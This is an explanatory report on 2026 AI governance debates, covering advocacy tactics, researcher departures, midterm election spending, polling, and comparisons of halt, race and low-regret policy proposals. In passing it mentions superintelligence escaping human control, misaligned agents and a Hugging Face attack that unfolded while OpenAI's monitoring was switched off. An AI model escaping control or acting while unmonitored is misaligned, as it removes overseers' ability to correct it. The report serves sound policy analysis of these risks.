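Some advocates prefer to work quietly with officials because they think an alarmed public would be unpredictable. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says they imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

Advocates also need something to ask for once people are listening. In 2024 the LessWrong user robo warned in *robo's Shortform* that the movement had no plan for when 40% of people shared its fears. Almost nobody on the site was writing about what governments should do at that point. MIRI's draft treaty has since filled part of that gap.

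MIRI also tries to reach the public directly. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp in Berkeley that MIRI helped fund in July for nearly 60 content creators. They lived there rent-free as long as they posted a short video every day. The videos did not have to be about AI, so it is hard to know how much the camp improved public understanding of it.

Public alarm can make officials easier to persuade. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz relays an account by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In the autumn, Soares arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came and asked questions such as how much time was left. But fear can also produce bad laws. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may use emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

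### Inside or outside the companies?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal, he found its safety work sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

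*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report in Yeniçağ, carries Coxon's statement at length. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they try to get there first. He was hopeful about an agreement between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, summed up the case for staying in the race in the title of a September article, "You can't do safety from second place". A leading company can study dangerous models early and has more influence over its competitors. Its employees can also influence the company. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that a revolt by OpenAI staff was part of the reason Greg Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation to a group that opposes strict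 AI rules.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, rejects this reasoning. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody can work at Anthropic and be serious about safety. Well-known safety researchers can make a dangerous project look respectable, even if their own work is useful.

Whether it is right to stay or leave may depend on the job. Coxon's research made models more capable, so he could not easily argue that staying made them safer. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone who works on alignment.

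Leaving also made it easier for Coxon to speak. Mowshowitz says that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing extinction publicly, though Hubinger's blunt reply to Coxon shows that some employees do so anyway. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* credits Coxon with helping to prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown four days later. That may be true, but Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement as his reasons.

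### Too much regulation or too little?

Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. In her view, badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident, which does very little harm compared with a catastrophe.

Suppose failing to restrict dangerous AI would be *k* times as bad as needlessly restricting safe AI. Restriction is then better if the probability that the AI is dangerous is above 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, a probability of 1% is enough.

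Some people would choose a much smaller *k*. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on a surge of investment that might not return after a pause. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If the two mistakes were equally bad, restriction would be justified only if the probability of danger were above 50%. Grace, however, thinks a very long stop is unlikely.

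Her argument works best for rules that only cause delay. A president could use a licensing office to favour loyal companies, and a poorly designed American limit could let a less careful developer abroad take the lead. Either outcome could make a catastrophe more likely, so someone who fears extinction can have good reason to worry about overregulation.

Others object to regulation because they expect companies to restrain themselves. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes Trump's technology adviser David Sacks, who says companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law.

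### Present harms and extreme harms

AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, usually give priority to harms that AI is already causing. They object to discriminatory hiring software and facial recognition, the exploitation of workers, and mass surveillance. Some say that talk of extinction distracts people from these problems and from the companies responsible for them.

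Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, to test whether attention to catastrophic AI risks distracts from immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose between a hearing on superintelligence and one on hiring software.

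Critics also say the warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread this message would not discourage their own staff from discussing it.

The two camps have cooperated where their concerns overlap. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, who wants safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". Such safeguards would help against both secret surveillance and accidents like the Hugging Face attack. In June, tech workers and unions launched a joint political group, Guardrails Alliance, with $5 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026).

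People who fear the same harms still have different priorities because those harms require different policies. Limiting frontier training doesn't stop an ordinary hiring program from discriminating, and auditing that program does nothing to contain a misaligned agent.

### Populist allies

Populists on the left and right also want to restrain AI companies. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator exists, a moratorium on new data centres, and a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about job losses, child safety, the power of technology companies and threats to religious values.

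Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same Washington conference in September, but Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI. They could support the same domestic regulator and still oppose each other over the international agreement that a halt requires.

The left has gained more from this issue so far. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents in November.

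### Money from AI companies and their staff

Both sides of the debate spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The table combines figures from Curi, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

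| Group | Aim | Money raised | Midterm spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | $125 million, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | More than $63 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter regulation | $11.7 million | Not given |

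*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred Public First from spending millions of dollars of its donations on elections. Amodei has given the network $1 million of his own money.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. By Sledge's count, the race accounted for more than 40% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

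Leading the Future won, but its victory mobilised AI safety supporters and contributed to the revolt at OpenAI. Both networks then became more cautious, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

When NDTV Profit reported the November results, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won ten of 17. These results are weak evidence of which network was more effective, since many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The candidates it backed also didn't always agree with its funders. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that they oppose. But access to a few lawmakers may be enough to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one.

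Leicht expects far more money to reach AI safety groups as employees of AI companies grow rich from public share sales. He warns that only a few organisations can use it, and that they mostly share the same tactics. If the money is too visible and goes to too few groups, it could provoke a backlash against AI safety as a whole. He wants donors to support groups with a wider range of political views.

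Curi reports that Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. Some Democrats have criticised Guardrails Alliance for opposing members of their party, because they fear this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

### What voters want

Most Americans are worried about AI, but how worried they seem depends on the question. The table describes recent polls as the press and commentators reported them, so the original wording of the questions may differ slightly. The poll on voting decisions comes from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

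| Poll | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| David Shor, autumn 2026 | AI is very or somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss in five to ten years | 80% |
| David Shor, autumn 2026 | It is very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
| National poll, autumn 2026 | AI development should slow down or stop | Nearly 80% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Opposed to AI data centres in their local area | 70% |
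| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote | 56% |

Someone who sees a 5% risk could reasonably say that AI "could" threaten humanity's survival, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that most people expect extinction. Likewise, "slow down or stop" includes both people who agree with Amodei and people who want a complete halt.

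The exit poll on voting decisions asked about AI and data centres together, and many people oppose data centres for local reasons such as their environmental impact. When Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came only 22nd, about level with crime, but its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

People's priorities are clearer when a survey asks about a trade-off. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Some of the 80% may have cared mainly about their data. Mentioning China seems to change opinions less than many politicians assume. Shor found that large majorities in both parties still wanted immediate government action after his poll raised the risk of falling behind.

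## How do the goals compare, and which policies serve several of them?

Researchers have tried at least four times to compare the goals of AI governance. Each comparison divides the field differently, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The comparisons still help show what each goal depends on and which policies people with different goals could all support.

### Fifteen perspectives or three strategies

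*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) has the longest list, with 15 perspectives. Some resemble end states. "Containing" means delaying the most powerful AI or never building it, "partisan" means backing one developer in the race, and "coalitional" means creating a joint programme. Others are ways of working, such as training people who can advise leaders at a critical moment. Two reflect doubt that advanced AI deserves priority, and the fifteenth is a placeholder for any perspective Maas had not thought of.

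Maas is uncertain about both the technology and the politics, so he prefers a mixture of research, alignment work, flexible regulation and better institutions. He would switch to containing AI if alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed. He acknowledges that his background in international law probably biases him towards regulation and against purely technical plans.

One reader replied that people should do more or less everything on the list. Maas agrees that a mixture makes sense for now, but points out that some of the plans conflict. Helping one developer win makes it harder to build a joint programme. Some people want to talk openly to officials about human-level AI, while others think their plans will go better if nobody mentions it.

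A simpler scheme from 2024 compares only three strategies: cooperative regulation, a Western race for a decisive lead, and a global moratorium. In this scheme, the best strategy depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will transform the world. Cooperative regulation is best if the transformation is decades away, regardless of how hard alignment is. A race looks better if there are less than five years left and alignment is fairly easy, and a moratorium looks better if time is short and alignment is very hard. Cooperative regulation has the fewest dangers of its own and is the easiest to change later, but there may be too little time for it if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right.

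These preferences apply to someone who starts out indifferent between the three strategies and thinks all of them are possible. In practice, a moratorium is probably the hardest to achieve. The strategy a government tries first also matters. A government can turn cooperative regulation into a moratorium by tightening the rules, but after years of racing it will struggle to persuade its rivals to trust it.

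### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios by how much of each harm they involve. One of them, "Light-touch", is close to the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government control.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
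| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, the halt is at least as good as every alternative against every harm. The only reasons to choose something else would then be practical, such as the difficulty of setting up a halt and the delay in AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher list both drawbacks but do not rate them.

MIRI's commitments probably affect the ratings. Barnett and Scher think that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default, so they rate the risk of losing control as high in the two scenarios where developers keep going at full speed. They also rate the halt as if governments had already set it up and were keeping to it. Someone who shares Bostrom's fear that enforcement could lead to totalitarian rule might rate the halt's risk of lock-in as high.

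The comparison also depends on the choice of scenarios. The table has no row for a slow, shared path, and it includes defensive technology only as a way to improve the light-touch scenario. Barnett and Scher say they may have misrepresented other people's positions, partly because earlier descriptions were often vague.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's nine visions

Delaney and colleagues' report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes nine strategic visions. BlueDot's online course unit *Visions of Victory* explains that the visions differ in whether companies or governments control AI and in how centralised its development is. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility, which MIRI's table leaves out, and for the risk of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. They call these ratings subjective.

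Including feasibility makes the comparison fairer to plans that are modest but achievable. Leaving out misuse could make it much less fair. In MIRI's table, the light-touch scenario is at least as good as a US national project against every harm except misuse, where the national project has a clear advantage. A reader mainly worried about engineered pathogens could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same plans.

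### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how people can agree about the dangers and still choose different goals. Let *p* be the chance that alignment takes more than a decade. Suppose that racing with a lead ends in catastrophe 60% of the time if alignment takes that long, and 5% of the time if it does not. The overall risk from racing is

0.60*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.55*p*.

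Suppose also that a halt ends in catastrophe 10% of the time either way, perhaps because someone cheats or a dictator takes over the system that enforces it. The halt is then safer when *p* is above 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the halt ends in catastrophe 25% of the time, *p* has to be above 0.20/0.55, or about 36%.

| Chance that alignment takes over a decade | Risk from racing | Safer choice if a halt fails 10% of the time | Safer choice if a halt fails 25% of the time |
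|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Race | Race |
| 20% | 16% | Halt | Race |
| 80% | 49% | Halt | Halt |

Two people who both put *p* at 20% can disagree about a halt because one trusts inspections more. A successful trial of monitoring equipment might resolve their disagreement. Someone who puts *p* at 80% would prefer even a halt that failed 40% of the time, which helps to explain why doubts about enforcement do not deter MIRI. Better inspections would persuade someone at 5% only if they brought the halt's failure rate below 8%.

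The example leaves out what people lose by waiting. If a person considers ten years without new medicines and economic growth as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe, the first threshold doubles from 9% to 18%. The example also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, although people might one day overthrow a dictatorship but could not recover from extinction. Finally, it includes only two choices, although pacing or a shared path might be better than both for someone in the middle.

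Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the halt's failure rate is unrelated to *p*. Suppose a halt's only danger is that it might collapse, and that the race would then resume with the same odds as before. A halt with a 50% chance of collapse would carry half the risk of racing, and trying a halt would be safer than racing whenever the chance of collapse was below 100%. An opponent of the halt must therefore believe that a failed attempt would leave the world worse off than no attempt, that enforcement is itself dangerous, or that the harm from delay outweighs the reduction in risk. Opponents make all three arguments, which are more relevant than the prediction that a halt would not last.

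### Policies that help under most goals

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement on broad aims. It argues that humanity needs a way to live with AI that leaves people meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Supporters of deterrence or a shared path could accept both aims. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence would accept the aim of stability, but might not want to live alongside the most powerful AI at all.

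Agreement is easier to find on particular policies. The table gives a rough judgement of how seven of them would affect each end state.

| Policy | Halt | Slow, shared path | National lead or deterrence | Resilience | Dispersed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security at AI developers | Helps | Helps | Helps a lead, can weaken deterrence | Helps | Helps |
| Verification research | Helps | Helps | Helps deterrence | Little effect | Mixed |
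| Government expertise | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if courts and Congress have it too |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Wider US lead | Mixed | Mixed | Helps a lead, strains deterrence | Can give defenders time | Mostly harms |
| A single development project | Mixed | Harms | Helps a lead, may provoke attack | Mostly harms | Harms, unless several states share control |
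| Open release of frontier models | Harms | Harms | Harms | Disputed | Mostly helps |

Delaney and colleagues give security as their example of a policy that is desirable under almost every vision. Stolen model weights could restart a race during a halt, erase a national lead or give criminals a model before anyone had prepared for it. Deterrence is a partial exception because it depends on rival states being able to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

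Verification research helps anyone who might want an agreement later, including a government that plans to negotiate from a position of strength. It matters less to people who rely on resilience. Its main risk is to the goal of keeping power dispersed, because a president could switch off an opponent's chips with a device built for regulators.

Technical expertise in government is useful whether officials want to stop AI, want to speed up its safe use, or conclude that a warning is false. CNAS (2025) found that this knowledge is still concentrated in a handful of companies. It also expects that what companies voluntarily share with the government won't be enough as they come to have more to lose from openness.

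Incident reporting has the broadest appeal, because every plan relies on noticing when something has gone wrong. Current laws leave a large gap in what companies must report. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would cover models that a company uses only internally, including those that could substantially speed up AI research.

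A wider US lead, a single project and open release are different because they change who has powerful AI, so more money or better design cannot remove the disagreement over them. Chinese and American officials could both welcome a better way to detect runaway agents, but they could not both welcome a wider US lead.

### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

The fullest recent attempt to find policies with wide appeal is Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. They wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in response to the AI employees' letter. They found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less certainty about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They therefore wanted policies that people would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. Each one had to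 meet five criteria:

1. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. It should be cheap, or have other clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. It should not put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

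Their 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | What IFP recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on how far AI does their research; Congress requires disclosure of risk management and models' intended behaviour, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI; clear roles for each agency; better intelligence on foreign AI and on threats to American developers |
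| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | A consortium of CAISI and industry; shared hardware for tests; prizes; a fully verifiable data centre; federal research programmes; independent monitoring of foreign compute |
| Resilience | 2 | Investment in cybersecurity and in biosecurity |
| US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and chips; action against distillation; records of chip sales; guidelines for protecting model weights; more electricity; easier construction of data centres |
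| International options | 2 | Joint guidelines and verification work with China; cooperation between national AI institutes |

Seven of the 23 recommendations, the largest group, aim to extend the US lead. This is one of the policies whose value depends most on the goal. IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Some measures in this group would also help people who want a treaty, since inspectors would need records of chip sales and every plan needs protection against theft. But a supporter of a halt could greatly regret the two recommendations for more electricity and data centres, because they would increase the computing power available for a race if an agreement collapsed.

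The criteria also reflect IFP's concern for innovation. A halt could hardly meet the third criterion, because it would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small. MIRI's Off Switch would do better, and IFP's verification proposals would put part of it in place. However, someone who does not trust governments to control the world's chips might judge that an Off Switch fails the fifth criterion.

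Some of the recommendations would be voluntary. IFP wants companies to publish far more about how AI research is changing, including how they divide compute between uses and how often people review AI's work, but it opposes requiring this by law. It would limit compulsory disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents. CNAS's warning about voluntary promises applies here because companies will have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy when AI starts making the biggest research advances.

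### Pacing by threshold

IFP considers "pacing" too vague and proposes its own version. CAISI, with advice from companies and outside experts, would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute away from that research. The company could use those resources to bring existing AI to more customers or to work on safety and resilience.

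IFP compares a dangerous acceleration to having weekly or even daily jumps in hacking ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos. Preventing that would still allow much faster progress than today's and leave plenty of room for new products and scientific discoveries.

The proposal could appeal to people who disagree about whether automated research will ever speed up progress dramatically. Skeptics lose little by accepting a threshold at that level, because they expect nobody to reach it, while people who expect the speedup next year get a plan in advance. Amodei would make his thresholds binding, whereas IFP would only change the company's incentives, and it has not said how strong those should be. A company that expected to reach superintelligence first might turn down even a very large subsidy.

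In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They do not think the present level of automation justifies pacing, but they want the guidelines ready so that a frightened government does not adopt a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

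### Are low-regret policies enough?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a more general case for preparing first. They assume that AI could transform the world within ten years, that nobody can yet say how, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the necessary institutions will take years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building expertise, sources of information and legal powers. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to self-regulation and to restricting frontier models until developers prove them safe.

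BlueDot's course points out that Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, support fairly similar policies. Agreement between people with such different forecasts is a good sign that a policy will be useful across many futures, but it does not show that the policy suits every goal. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tested whether 20 policy options for Europe would strengthen its strategic position in five scenarios, and found that all of them performed well in each. Someone in Washington or Beijing could accept every result and still oppose the policies, because the test measured only Europe's position.

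Low-regret policies also lack the end state that Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* calls for. Winter and Bullock want to keep governments able to choose well, which is worthwhile but leaves the choice still to be made.

Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that security, expertise and incident reporting together reduce the risk from racing by a fifth. For someone who puts *p* at 10%, the risk falls from 10.5% to 8.4%, which is now below the 10% risk from a halt, so that person might be satisfied. For someone who puts *p* at 80%, it falls only from 49% to 39%. The second person should still support the measures, but would be right to say that they are nowhere near enough.

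Time is another limit. IFP's verification programme would start with prototypes and test sites, and most of the methods need years of development. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, the most important measures will be those officials can finish in months, such as reporting rules and placing government experts inside companies. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait for unmistakable evidence will probably have missed the chance for a measured response. If the shortest forecasts are right, even a government that starts preparing carefully now could miss that chance.

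### Does preparing to slow down make it more likely?

Preparation makes a slowdown easier to carry out and to trust. A president with a tested way to count chips and a draft plan has more to offer China than one who must develop both during a crisis. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes IFP's recommendations as giving countries more options as AI grows more powerful. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which supports pacing.

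Preparation could also weaken the political will for a slowdown, since companies can point to a verification programme as a reason to keep going. A slowdown needs both political will and working tools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of enough political will is 30% and that preparation raises the chance of having the tools from 20% to 80%. If the two are independent, the chance of having both rises from 6% to 24%. Even if preparation halved the chance of political will, the chance of having both would be 12%, twice the original figure. Preparation would make a slowdown less likely overall only if it cut the chance of political will below 7.5%.

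That much complacency seems unlikely, and there is a little recent evidence against it. About seven weeks after the employees wrote to ask for the means to slow down, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. Their letter evidently didn't prevent his request, though it may not have caused it.

There is stronger evidence that people can have a safeguard and not use it. OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A pacing threshold could also go unused if officials had to decide whether anyone had crossed it while under pressure from companies and with China close behind. Congress could reduce that danger by passing a law in advance that requires work above the threshold to stop unless officials publicly justify letting it continue. Preparation would then be much more likely to lead to a slowdown, but companies that expected to reach the threshold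 would no longer see preparation as a low-regret policy.
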